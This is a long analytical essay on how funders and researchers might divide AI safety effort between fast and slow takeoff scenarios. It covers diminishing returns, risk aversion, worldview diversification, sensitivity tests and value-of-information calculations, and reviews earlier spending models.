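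In Gan's scenario, moving from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in all areas takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under one policy, a lab first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its usual development path with a delay of up to a year. This reduces the risk to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity at which the policy guarantees its limits on risk and delay. The scenario's inputs are illustrative judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the drop in risk illustrates what the mechanism can do and is not a forecast.

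A pause can also make the takeoff that follows faster. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's scenario. If a lab stopped capability research for a year at the start and then returned to its usual share of computing power, the scenario's equations imply that the remaining development would take about 11 months instead of 18. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) raises the same danger for international agreements, which could leave a large stock of unused computing power if they collapsed.

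The timing of a slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down before AI automates coding would delay takeoff more than lengthen it. It would rather slow down late in takeoff, when the risk is higher and AI can help with safety research. But a country that waits until then may do harm if it slows down alone. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), some rules that slow the leading country late in takeoff reduce its own risk but raise the world's, because a racing rival catches up when its systems are already very capable.

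Even if both countries stop, growing computing power makes a pause harder to sustain. In Gan's calibration, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of a pause, but under six months after two years. This leaves less time to respond to cheating, and an agreement remains worthwhile for both sides for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. Research on verification might therefore lengthen takeoff more than general campaigning for a pause.

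There is now some demand for such tools. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that employees of the leading labs asked the US government in July to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. But no lab can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One company's restraint may also have little effect on the overall speed of takeoff, so most of the opportunity lies in rules that bind several companies or countries.

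The AI Futures Project's example supposes that a well-run system of risk limits would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. On those figures, a one-percentage-point increase in the probability that the government adopts such a system is worth roughly $0.0035\,V$, as much as about the last 11 units of safety work in the two-scenario example with $k$ at 0.1.

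## Judging other reasons to spread effort

Diminishing returns are a good reason to divide effort between fast and slow takeoffs, and the 76:24 split in the two-scenario example already accounts for them. Other reasons people give are that nobody knows the probabilities, that a single bet might fail, that values differ, and that funders learn by trying things. Some of these are good reasons to depart from the calculated split, but they don't all favour a more even one.

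### Uncertainty about the probabilities

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 10% and another at 50%, and a planner thinks each is equally likely to be right. It may seem that this planner should hedge more than someone who is sure the chance is 30%. But if both maximise expected value, they should choose the same split. Let $G_F$ be the amount a plan adds to the chance of success in a fast takeoff and $G_S$ the amount it adds in a slow one. The plan's expected gain is then

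$$\tfrac12\,(0.1\,G_F+0.9\,G_S)+\tfrac12\,(0.5\,G_F+0.5\,G_S)=0.3\,G_F+0.7\,G_S.$$

This holds for every plan, so the best plan for a 30% chance is also best for the undecided planner.

Planners should average the forecasters' probabilities and then calculate the split, rather than average the splits the forecasters prefer. A forecaster who gives a probability of 10% would choose 12:88, and one who gives 50% would choose 100:0. Those splits average to 56:44, which does about 2% less good than 76:24, the split calculated from the average probability of 30%.

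An average isn't enough for every input. As earlier examples showed, uncertainty about the baseline or about a threshold can reverse the answer even when the average stays the same. Uncertainty about the probability also matters if it is linked to another input. Perhaps the forecaster who says 50% expects today's methods to produce the takeoff, which would make fast-takeoff work 1.5 times as useful as the example assumes. The one who says 10% thinks progress needs a new idea, which would make the work half as useful. Its average usefulness hasn't changed, but the weight on the fast takeoff is now

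$$\tfrac12\,(0.5\times1.5)+\tfrac12\,(0.1\times0.5)=0.4,$$

and the best split moves from 76:24 to 96:4.

Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that people who can't settle on one probability, and are averse to that ambiguity, can have a good reason to divide money among charities. In the extreme case, they judge each plan by whichever plausible probability makes it look worst, instead of averaging.

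In the takeoff example, an aversion to ambiguity can push the split a long way in either direction, depending on what the planner is worried about. Someone worried about achieving little should plan as if the chance of a fast takeoff were 10%, because extra work achieves less in a slow takeoff. The resulting split is 12:88 (fast:slow). Someone worried about how the world will turn out should plan as if the chance were 50%, which gives 100:0, because success is less likely in a fast takeoff (10%, compared with 70% in a slow one, on the earlier figures). Anyone who appeals to ambiguity aversion therefore has to say which result they fear.

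### The fear of backing the wrong scenario

In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg argued that people who give small amounts and care only about the recipients should choose a single charity. A donor who gives $100 to the aid organisation CARE has judged it the best use of $100. The gift is too small to change CARE's needs noticeably, so the same judgement applies to the next $100. Being unsure which option is best is no reason to split, as *The one charity theorem* also argues.

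Landsburg also asked donors to imagine that a stranger had just given $100 to CARE. Few would respond by switching their own gift from CARE to a cancer charity. The stranger's $100 does as much for CARE as their own would, so having already given $100 themselves shouldn't make them switch either. He concluded that people who split small donations mostly do so for the satisfaction of having helped many causes.

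Some experimental evidence supports this. Clair Null asked 200 donors to divide a gift among charities that received different rates of matching funds. Most gave to several development charities with similar missions, giving up matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. Personal satisfaction seemed to motivate two thirds of those who split their gifts. The rest appeared risk-averse, a motive that Landsburg's explanation leaves out.

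Philosophers disagree about whether that aversion is reasonable. Buchak thinks a rational person may give the worse results of a gamble more weight than their probabilities alone would. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people choosing on behalf of others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare, though he accepts that choices about one's own life may be different. He grants that there are other reasons to split donations in realistic cases, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-makers rather than ordinary donors.

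Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify which risk they mean. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an aversion to one's own efforts being useless from an aversion to the world going badly. To adapt the paper's main example, suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and a researcher can choose between a general-purpose project and one that helps only in a fast takeoff. The numbers measure how good the world will be.

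| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| General-purpose project | 20 | 10 |
| Fast-takeoff project | 10 | 21 |

Nobody who cares only about the state of the world, however cautious, has a reason to choose the general-purpose project over the fast-takeoff one. With either project, there is an even chance that the world will score 10. The other half of the time, it will score 20 with the general-purpose project and 21 with the fast-takeoff one. A researcher who hates wasted work may still prefer the general-purpose project, because it adds 10 whatever happens, while the fast-takeoff project has an even chance of adding nothing.

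This caution can reduce the expected good by much more than one point. If researchers value their own contribution at its square root, a common way to represent risk aversion, they will choose the general-purpose project unless the other project adds more than 40 in a fast takeoff. They could then give up as much as half of the expected good.

JKM (2022), in *Against philanthropic diversification*, uses a similar example to argue that small donors should never spread their gifts to reduce risk. One reader replied that people who want to make a difference in every possible future have already rejected the test used to argue against them. Their position is consistent, but it is no longer purely about helping others. Greaves and colleagues set out to show only that.

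The same preference can make a whole group less effective. Suppose two researchers can each do general-purpose work that counts as 0.45 units in either takeoff, or specialised work that counts as one unit in one takeoff and nothing in the other. If both do general-purpose work, they contribute 0.9 units in total either way. If one specialises in fast takeoffs and the other in slow ones, they contribute one unit either way, although one of them will have contributed nothing. Greaves and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two cautious people each choose a safe way to save lives and cause needless harm, because two risky choices would together have saved the same number for certain.

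### Hedging against a bad outcome for the world

In the two-scenario example, a planner who is averse to the world going badly would still choose the original 76:24 split. Success is worth the same in both takeoffs, so the only possible results are success and failure. The best plan is therefore the one with the highest overall chance of success, however cautious the planner is.

Risk aversion starts to matter when some successes are worth more than others. If success after a slow takeoff is worth 1.54 times as much, an expected-value maximiser chooses an even split. Cautious planners care less about the extra value of the better future and more about avoiding failure, so they move some effort back towards the fast takeoff. Buchak illustrates caution by weighting an 80% chance of a better result as 64%, and a 40% chance as 16%. With this weighting, and $k$ at 0.1, the split becomes 52:48.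 Even planners who cared almost only about avoiding failure would go no further than 76:24.

Anyone hedging on the world's behalf also has to account for everyone else's work. If most people are preparing for a slow takeoff, a cautious donor may do best to put everything into preparing for a fast one, because this makes the world's portfolio more balanced even though the donor's own looks reckless.

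Motivation is a better reason for individuals to choose safer projects. In an earlier paper on splitting donations, Snowden (2015) found no justification for risk aversion in a single act of giving, but suggested that it may help people keep giving over time. Suppose a safer project does 10% less expected good each year than a riskier one, but a researcher would stay in the field for ten years on the safer project and only eight on the riskier one. The ten years of safer work would then do as much expected good as nine years of the riskier work, one more than the researcher would otherwise do. But researchers should be honest about whether they would leave. In the August interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord warned that feeling like a "chump" when events overtake a project doesn't mean choosing it was a mistake.

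### Uncertainty about values

Coefficient Giving puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible, an approach called worldview diversification that it developed under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Its reason for spreading money this way has little to do with forecasts. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These can include beliefs about facts, morality and how to reason under uncertainty. One worldview might favour helping the global poor, another reducing the suffering of farm animals and another preventing global catastrophes.

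Part of Karnofsky's case is ordinary expected value. One of ten worldviews might be five times as good a guide to giving as each of the others. If ten times as much money achieves only twice as much good, putting everything behind the best worldview achieves 10 units of good, while dividing the money equally achieves 14. This is the argument from diminishing returns again, and it can't justify funding a worldview whose opportunities look thousands of times worse.

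The more distinctive argument is that some values have no common unit. Open Philanthropy later gave an example with chickens, in which the same beliefs favor different choices depending on the unit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's life matters 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, say a billion. The average is about 500 million, so helping 1,000 people is far better.

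An expected-value model can't settle a question like this until someone chooses a single unit. Open Philanthropy instead planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected to recommend putting at least half of the capital toward improving the long-term future and about 10% toward straightforward charity. Karnofsky compared this to an agreement among people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. Each might promise to share, because sharing would reduce what the rich one could achieve by perhaps half but would help everyone else enormously.

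*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current statement, accepts that the approach will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It describes the claim that moral views can't be compared on one scale as controversial, and says it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area.

Uncertainty about the probabilities of fast and slow takeoffs is not in itself a reason to divide effort between them. Two people who disagree about takeoff speed disagree about a fact, and probabilities can represent that disagreement. Worldviews matter for the value of success, $V$. On one view, success might be 1.54 times as valuable after a slow takeoff as after a fast one, because only the very best futures matter much. On another, all worlds free of catastrophe might be equally good, which would make the ratio 1. Someone who doubts that the two views measure value in the same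 unit shouldn't just average 1.54 and 1.

Separate buckets don't automatically produce a fair compromise either. Suppose each of two views has a bucket of 50 units, out of 100 in total. Under the view that values both takeoffs equally, the best split puts 76 units on the fast one, so all 50 units in its bucket go there. Under the other view, the best split puts only 50 units on the fast takeoff. Those are already covered, so its own 50 go to the slow one. The result is exactly the split the second view would recommend for the whole budget, so giving the first view its own bucket has changed nothing. Open Philanthropy anticipated that its buckets might need to make deals with one another, and a compromise here would require one.

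Small donors may also have a reason to split when their values conflict. A reader of JKM's essay imagined two equally plausible moral views. One option scores 4 on the first view and −1 on the second, another scores −1 and 4, and a compromise scores 1 on both. Giving half to each of the first two options scores 1.5 on both views, which beats the compromise however the two scales compare. JKM replied that he would handle moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected value, but that works only if he can convert the two scales to a common unit.

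### Learning and keeping expertise alive

A small programme can be worth funding for what it makes possible later. Tomasik (2013), writing about charities, argues that trying many start-ups and seeing which work is better than hoping to pick the best one in advance. He limits the argument to giving that produces feedback. Karnofsky adds that staff who know a field can expand a programme quickly if the funder changes its mind about what matters.

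A funder can keep such an option open while giving up little expected gain. With a budget of 50 units, the best plan in the two-scenario example puts everything into the fast takeoff. Moving five units to a slow-takeoff programme reduces the expected gain by only 1.3%. Suppose the funder will have another 50 units later, when it may be clear that takeoff will be slow. If a funder with an existing programme can use all 50 well, and one starting from nothing would waste half of them, having the programme adds about 20 times the gain given up to start it. Starting the programme is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 5% chance that the funder will need to expand it in this way.

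The assumption that a new programme would waste half its money is invented. It is probably too pessimistic for a slow takeoff, which may leave a year or more to hire people. It suits a fast takeoff better, because nobody can build a research team from nothing in eight weeks. A funder concentrating on slow takeoffs therefore has more reason to keep a small fast-takeoff programme than a funder concentrating on fast takeoffs has to keep a small slow-takeoff one.

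Funding work on slow takeoffs can show whether good researchers are available, how much others are already doing and how quickly the work produces results. These are all inputs to the model, but they won't reveal whether takeoff will be slow. The funder should decide in advance which findings would lead it to expand or stop the programme. Otherwise it can use "learning" as an excuse to keep funding anything. The programme also has to be big enough to produce useful evidence, and each new area takes up staff time.

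### Specialising within a diversified field

People differ in what they do well, so a field can cover every scenario while each person in it works on only one. Suppose one researcher can produce either three units of fast-takeoff work a year or one of slow-takeoff work, and another can produce either one unit of fast-takeoff work or two of slow-takeoff work. If both divide their time equally, they produce two units for the fast takeoff and 1.5 for the slow one. If each does only the work they are better at, they produce three units for the fast takeoff and two for the slow one.

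How much weight a person should give to skill depends on how well the field has already divided its effort. At the best split, another unit of effort is worth the same in either scenario, so each person should work where they produce more. In the two-scenario example, before the field has put in any effort, a unit is worth 4.3 times as much in the fast takeoff, so a person should choose the slow takeoff only if they would produce more than 4.3 times as much there.

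Delaney applies this idea to timelines. He thinks people at leading AI developers and in key government roles should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about when AI will arrive. His examples need some adjustment for takeoff speed. A security engineer at an AI company can act within days, so that job is unusually useful in a fast takeoff, whether the takeoff comes in 2028 or 2040. A student who joins the company in 2035 would be equally well placed for a fast takeoff in 2040.

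Ord agrees that individuals don't need to hedge against every timeline, as long as somebody is working on each plausible one. In *Broad Timelines*, he worries that people already working on AI safety may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it. If so, the field needs more of the people well suited to slow projects to keep doing them.

Specialisation can also help people with identical skills. Tomasik considers two altruists who each plan to join a start-up with a 3% chance of making them $10 million for charity. If a second $10 million would be worth much less than the first, they should join different companies, which nearly doubles the chance that at least one succeeds. Similarly, two safety teams choosing between equally promising methods for monitoring AI systems should try different ones, provided either method would be enough and the teams wouldn't gain much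 from working together.

Funders can specialise too. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin at least* argues that a grantee with only one funder loses some independence, and that a very large funder has more to lose from a controversial grant. The paper therefore argues that there is room for several medium-sized funders with different specialities. One of them could back slow-takeoff policy work that a dominant funder considers too risky for its reputation, even if both calculated the same ideal split for the field.

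| Reason to spread effort | Individual | Organisation | Dominant funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the probabilities | No, use the average | No, use the average | No, use the average |
| Own work might be useless | Only to stay motivated | Only to keep staff or donors | No |
| Values have no common unit | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Learning and ability to expand | Mostly through short trials | Yes, if it could expand later | Yes |
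| People have different skills | No, specialise | Only if its staff's skills vary | Yes, fund different specialists |

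## Testing how far the answer depends on disputed inputs

The 76:24 split in the two-scenario example comes from invented round numbers, and informed people disagree about most of the real values. Anyone who uses such a model needs to know how far the best split moves when an input changes, and how much good would be lost by keeping the old split.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and holds the others fixed. The last column gives the share of the achievable gain that a planner would lose by keeping the 76:24 split.

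| Input | New value | Best split, fast to slow | Loss from keeping 76:24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fast takeoff (30%) | 10% | 12:88 | 31% |
| | 20% | 44:56 | 6% |
| | 37.5% | 100:0 | 2% |
| | 50% | 100:0 | 6% |
| Baseline effort in the slow takeoff (200) | 50 | 31:69 | 16% |
| | 100 | 46:54 | 6% |
| | 400 | 100:0 | 5% |
| Tractability of the fast takeoff (equal to the slow) | Half | 36:64 | 10% |
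| Value of success after a slow takeoff (equal to the fast) | 1.54 times | 50:50 | 4% |
| Marginal value falls with (total effort) | Its square root | 30:70 | 9% |
| | Its square | 100:0 | 2% |

A small change to any one of three inputs is enough to move the whole budget to the fast takeoff. This happens if the probability of a fast takeoff is 37.5%, if the slow baseline is 280, or if work is 1.4 times as effective in a fast takeoff as in a slow one.

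The baseline is probably the hardest of these to pin down. With 20 units in the fast takeoff, the earlier estimates put the slow baseline at about 60 if the present field keeps growing, about 180 if AI workers do much of the research, and in the thousands if the public mobilises. The matching splits are 34:66, 70:30 and 100:0. Tractability has even less evidence behind it. Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. In his scenario, a regulator can keep its promises about both risk and delay only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes.

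Other inputs are no more certain. Cotton-Barratt's respondents gave estimates of total resources in 2015 that differed by a factor of 21. Forethought calls its comparison of future values a rough note and is less confident than usual in its methods. Changing the assumptions about spillovers alone can move the best split anywhere from 100:0 to 2:98.

Some disputed numbers don't affect the answer. If safety work were twice as productive in both takeoffs, the best split would still be 76:24. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers whether an AI company should take extra computing power for safety from its customers or from capability research. The answer is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed, a much-disputed number, is 75% or 25%. It depends much more on the share of computing power that already goes to capability research. If that share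 is above 64%, with Gan's other assumptions, the extra computing power should come from capability research even if customers could use everything that an earlier finish would free up. Published estimates of the share for OpenAI and Anthropic run from about half to about three quarters, so these estimates don't establish whether a company is above or below 64%.

### Why faster diminishing returns can mean more concentration

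In the last two rows of the table, the split goes from 30:70 to 100:0 as returns diminish faster. This is counterintuitive because diminishing returns are the usual reason to spread effort.

This happens because returns diminish with everyone's total effort, and other people have already put ten times as much into the slow takeoff. Before allowing for the probabilities, a unit of effort is therefore about 3.2 times as valuable in the fast takeoff if marginal value falls with the square root of the total, and 100 times as valuable if it falls with the square. The faster returns diminish, the more the planner should do to even out the totals, but a budget of 100 is too small to close the gap between baselines of 20 and 200.

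When others put equal effort into each takeoff, faster diminishing returns again spread the budget out. If they put 110 units into each, the whole budget should go to the slow takeoff, which is likelier, when marginal value is inversely proportional to total effort or to its square root. When marginal value is inversely proportional to the square of total effort, the best split is 17% to the fast takeoff and 83% to the slow one. A planner who argues for diversifying only because returns diminish quickly has left out what other people are doing.

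### What a wrong split costs

The splits in the table cover almost the whole range, but most of the losses are below 10%. The earlier comparison of wrong splits, which used the original inputs, showed a similar pattern. An even split lost only 3% of the achievable gain, while putting everything into the slow takeoff lost 48%.

These losses can also be expressed as wasted budget. The even split does as much good as about 94 units spent in the best way, so it wastes about 6. Matching the probabilities wastes about 20 units, and putting everything into the slow takeoff wastes 68.

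Agricultural economists noticed this pattern long ago. Pannell Discussions' *Flat-earth economics* (2006) describes a farmer in Western Australia spreading lime on acidic soil. The most profitable amount is 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any amount between 1.8 and 4.3 tonnes earns within 5% of the maximum. Similarly, in the two-scenario example, any split that gives the fast takeoff between 45 and 100 units is within 5% of the best.

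Doubling an allocation error roughly quadruples the loss. Giving the fast takeoff 10 units too few loses 0.4% of the gain, 20 too few loses 1.9%, and 40 too few loses 8.5%.

Pannell (2006) concludes in *Flat Earth Economics* that decision-makers often have a wide margin for error and can use it to pursue things the calculation leaves out. For example, a funder aiming for a 76:24 split might find an unusually good team working on slow takeoffs. Funding that team and ending up at 65:35 would reduce the expected gain by about half a percent, which the team's quality could easily make up for.

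The margin is limited, though. A planner who is certain that the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, when the evidence supports 50%, chooses 12:88 and loses 53% of the achievable gain. A planner who is certain that it is 50%, when the evidence supports 10%, chooses 100:0 and loses 52%. Someone who averages the two probabilities and chooses 76:24 loses 31% in one case and 6% in the other.

The margin for error also depends on smooth returns. If effort below a known threshold achieves nothing, an even split can fall short in every scenario. Even with smooth returns, a small percentage loss may matter when the stakes are large. If $k$ is 0.1, the best split adds 5.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and an even split gives up nearly 0.2 of those points. Many people would think that difference justifies a few hours of calculation, though perhaps not a year.

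### Changing several inputs together

Testing inputs one at a time can make a result look much more robust than it is. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42% failed to explore combinations of inputs properly. With ten uncertain inputs, varying one at a time leaves more than 99% of the possible combinations unexamined.

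In the takeoff example, suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, the slow baseline is 100, and work on the fast takeoff is half as tractable. If only one of these changes is made, keeping the 76:24 split loses 6%, 6% or 10% of the best split's expected value, respectively. With all three, the loss is 41% and the best split becomes 4:96. Errors can also cancel out. With a 20% chance of a fast takeoff and a slow baseline of 400, the best split is 84:16, close to the original 76:24.

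The next table shows how many of the 100 units the fast takeoff should get in 27 combinations.

| Probability of fast | Tractability of fast, relative to slow | Slow baseline 100 | Slow baseline 200 | Slow baseline 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 10% | Equal | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| 10% | Double | 20 | 38 | 75 |
| 30% | Half | 19 | 36 | 72 |
| 30% | Equal | 46 | 76 | 100 |
| 30% | Double | 82 | 100 | 100 |
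| 50% | Half | 53 | 87 | 100 |
| 50% | Equal | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | Double | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nine of the combinations put all the effort into the fast takeoff, two put all of it into the slow one, and the other 16 split it between them. A planner who knows only that the inputs lie in these ranges can't say which takeoff should get more.

A planner who thinks all 27 combinations are equally likely and wants to maximise expected value should choose a split of about 79:21. One who wants to minimise the largest possible percentage loss should choose about 47:53, which never loses more than 29%. The 76:24 split loses 56% in its worst case, where a fast takeoff is unlikely and hard to influence and the slow one is fairly neglected. Avoiding large losses therefore favours a more even split here, but that is a different aim from maximising expected value, and anyone who adopts it should say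 so.

### What it is worth to settle an input

An input can change the split a lot without being worth much research. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a measure health economists use for the value of research, called the expected value of partial perfect information. This is the most a decision-maker could expect to gain from learning one input exactly. It equals the average result of using the best plan for each possible value of the input, minus the average result of the best plan chosen without knowing that value.

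For example, the probability of a fast takeoff might be either 10% or 50%, with each equally plausible. A planner who can't tell should use 30%, choose 76:24 and expect to gain $0.550\,kV$. One who could find out would choose 12:88 in the first case and gain $0.375\,kV$, or 100:0 in the second and gain $0.896\,kV$. The average is

$$\tfrac12(0.375+0.896)\,kV=0.636\,kV,$$

which is about 16% more. That is worth a good deal. The planner could spend up to 21 of the 100 units on finding out and still come out ahead.

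| What the planner learns (each value equally plausible beforehand) | Increase in expected gain |
|---|---|
| Whether the probability of a fast takeoff is 25% or 35% | 1% |
| Whether it is 10% or 50% | 16% |
| Whether the slow baseline is 100 or 400 | 5% |
| Whether fast-takeoff work is half or 1.5 times as tractable as slow-takeoff work | 5% |

Settling a narrow disagreement is worth little. The gap between 10% and 50% is four times as wide as the gap between 25% and 35%, but closing it is worth about 14 times as much. Two forecasters who are already within ten percentage points of each other would gain more from debating the baseline.

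These figures are upper limits, because real research seldom settles a question. If a study could distinguish a 10% world from a 50% one but gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time, it would raise the expected gain by only 4%, so it would be worth doing only if its cost were correspondingly small. Jackson and colleagues call the gain from such an imperfect study the expected value of sample information.

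Even if the planner knew the exact probability, they still wouldn't know which takeoff was coming. Learning which one before spending anything would raise the expected gain by 49%. This suggests that early signs of takeoff speed, and money that can be redirected when they appear, may be worth more than a better forecast. But some signs may appear only after takeoff has begun, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to respond.

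Gan's model of computing power gives a less obvious example. He considered 13 possibilities for how safety research works and looked for one fixed rule that would do fairly well in all of them. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, the rule left catastrophe risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same kind of rule. The worst errors came from not knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities. In his main case, finding that out would cut the largest possible error from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research was weak would leave it at 5.9. This is because safety work that also advances capabilities changes which plans are feasible, while weak research makes all the plans worse but barely changes their ranking.

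### How much tlevin's answer depends on the weights

Of the published models, tlevin's is the easiest to test this way, though it concerns the dates of the most important decisions about AI, not takeoff speed. With leverage weights of 3 before 2029, 1 for each of the two middle periods and 1/3 after 2036, the four periods get 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the total.

Most of the weight on the period before 2029 comes from the ratio of 3. Cutting the ratio to 1 lowers that weight to 20%, and raising it to 10 increases the weight to 72%. The evidence for 3 is thin because it comes from Coefficient Giving's loosely related 2024 survey. But tlevin finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones, and suspects that the AI safety field's present effort isn't far from what the weighted numbers imply.

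The essay applies the weights to a student deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If the student's influence on a decision depends on how much work they have done by then, the degree reduces their influence early and increases it later. For instance, by the middle of 2029–2032, a student who starts work at once will have done about four years of work, while one who takes the degree first will have done two, equivalent to 2.8 years without the degree.

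If we assume that decisions are spread evenly within each period, we can roughly calculate how large a boost the degree would need to provide to be worth taking.

| Weight before 2029 | Weight after 2036 | Share of total before 2029 | Boost needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 38% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 44% | 58% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 20% | 48% |
| 3 | 1 | 35% | 44% |

With the assumed boost of 40%, the degree is worth taking only in the first row. This agrees with the essay, where importance alone favors the degree and adding leverage reverses the answer. But either weight is enough to reverse it by itself. Someone who rejects the weight of 3 and accepts the weight of 1/3 should still skip the degree, even though the first period's share has fallen by more than half.

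The result is just as sensitive to the 40% figure, which tlevin chose as an illustration. A degree that raised effectiveness by 60% would be worth taking in every row, and one that raised it by 30% would be worth taking in none. A student would therefore do better to examine the value of the degree than to spend a week refining their view of AI timelines.

### An earlier model of when to spend

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published the most elaborate public model in this area in October 2022, through the Center on Long-Term Risk. It came with a notebook in which readers could enter their own numbers.

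In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence build up with diminishing returns and together make up "preparedness", $S$. If AGI arrives when preparedness is $S$, the chance of success is

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}.$$

$S_0$ is the preparedness at which success is 50% likely, and $l$ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The returns curve is S-shaped, like those discussed earlier. The best spending plan has the highest average $Q$ over possible arrival dates, with successes in later years discounted slightly.

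Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should usually spend between 5% and 35% of its capital a year. They estimated that the AI risk community was then spending at most 3%. The recommended rate was highest when the safety problem was hard and the median arrival date was 2030. It fell to about 5 or 6% when the problem was equally hard but the median was 2050.

The S-shaped curve explains some of the stranger results. A rich funder can spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, where each dollar does the most, while a poorer one does better to save until it can get there. Multiplying the starting money by ten roughly doubles the model's measure of success, and dividing it by ten reduces the measure to 29% of its original value.

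The gain from choosing the best spending rate varied as much as it did in the two-scenario example. The best plan was 39% better than spending a steady 2% a year on research and 2% on influence when the median date was 2030 and the problem was of medium difficulty, but less than 2% better when the median date was 2050 and the problem was hard.

Cook and Corlouer also ran a Monte Carlo test, drawing random values for nearly all of the model's roughly 40 inputs at once to find which plan did best on average. Saltelli and colleagues recommend this kind of joint test. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These numbers are rough because the test used few samples, but both plans still involve spending faster than the community did.

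Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the starting money became wrong almost immediately. Just over half of the wealth they counted in the effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. In their table, halving the starting money lowers the measure of success by 31%. This is a good argument for publishing ranges, because their range for the starting money, $1 billion to $15 billion around an estimate of $4 billion, was wide enough to cover such a loss.

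### Trammell's objections

The economist Philip Trammell, who had also built models of philanthropic spending, replied that the approach was largely right for someone who could direct the whole AI safety budget. But a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes this a problem in game theory. Such problems become very hard to solve as the modeller adds realistic details, so Trammell had used a simpler model in his own work. This was part of the reason he had reached different conclusions.

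He also found what he considered a serious error in how the model handled a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows AGI is about to arrive and can spend quickly. The value of spending before and after the alarm seemed to depend on the units of money.

The problem comes from using different powers for the two periods. By default, the model counted a year's research spending $x$ as $x^{0.3}$ before the alarm and $x^{0.05}$ after it. If spending is a billion dollars, then $x$ is 1 when measured in billions, and both powers give 1, so the money seems equally useful in either period. Measured in millions, $x$ is 1,000, and the powers give 7.9 and 1.4, so the same money seems 5.6 times as useful before the alarm. Trammell had only skimmed the model, but he judged its mistakes large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. He encouraged others to start from it and check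 the details closely.

Cook accepted that it was fair to question the assumption of a single funder. He thought the assumption worked well enough because people working on AI risk share a goal, and because he guessed that their work did little to change how much AI companies put into safety. He replied that the units error did not affect the main results, because they assumed no spending after an alarm. To fix the error in future, he planned to use the same power in both periods, with a multiplier for the difference.

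That is a reasonable defence of the main results. It is a weaker defence of the finding that a fire alarm would raise the measure of success by 36% or 56%, depending on its length, because those figures rely on the part of the model that Trammell criticised. The assumption of a single funder matters more for anyone adapting the model to takeoff scenarios, where much depends on what others do.

Two months later, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used an extended version of the model to estimate the value of better forecasts. A funder that went from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changed its spending to match, would do 40% better. The opposite change would improve its results by 20%. Like the 16% in the two-scenario example, these gains come from correcting a large error, and they give little reason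 to pay for small refinements to a forecast.

### What to report

Health economists have a standard checklist for studies that value information, which Kunst, Siu and Drummond, in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards Value of Information (CHEERS VOI)*, helped to draw up. A model for dividing AI safety effort needs a shorter one. Anyone publishing such a model should state:

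- whether the scenarios differ in arrival date or in takeoff speed, where the boundaries lie, and which scenario includes futures where AI stalls;
- who is deciding, how large their budget is, and how they expect other people to respond to it;
- what work the baseline includes, up to what date, and whether AI systems do any of it;
- which returns curve the model uses and why, with the result for at least one other curve and for a threshold;
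- where each number came from, including who supplied it, what question they answered, and whether it is a measurement, a forecast or a guess;
- what moral assumption lies behind the value of success in each scenario;
- the range of splits within 5% of the best one, as well as the best one itself;
- how the answer changes when several inputs move together, and the values at which the whole budget goes to one scenario;
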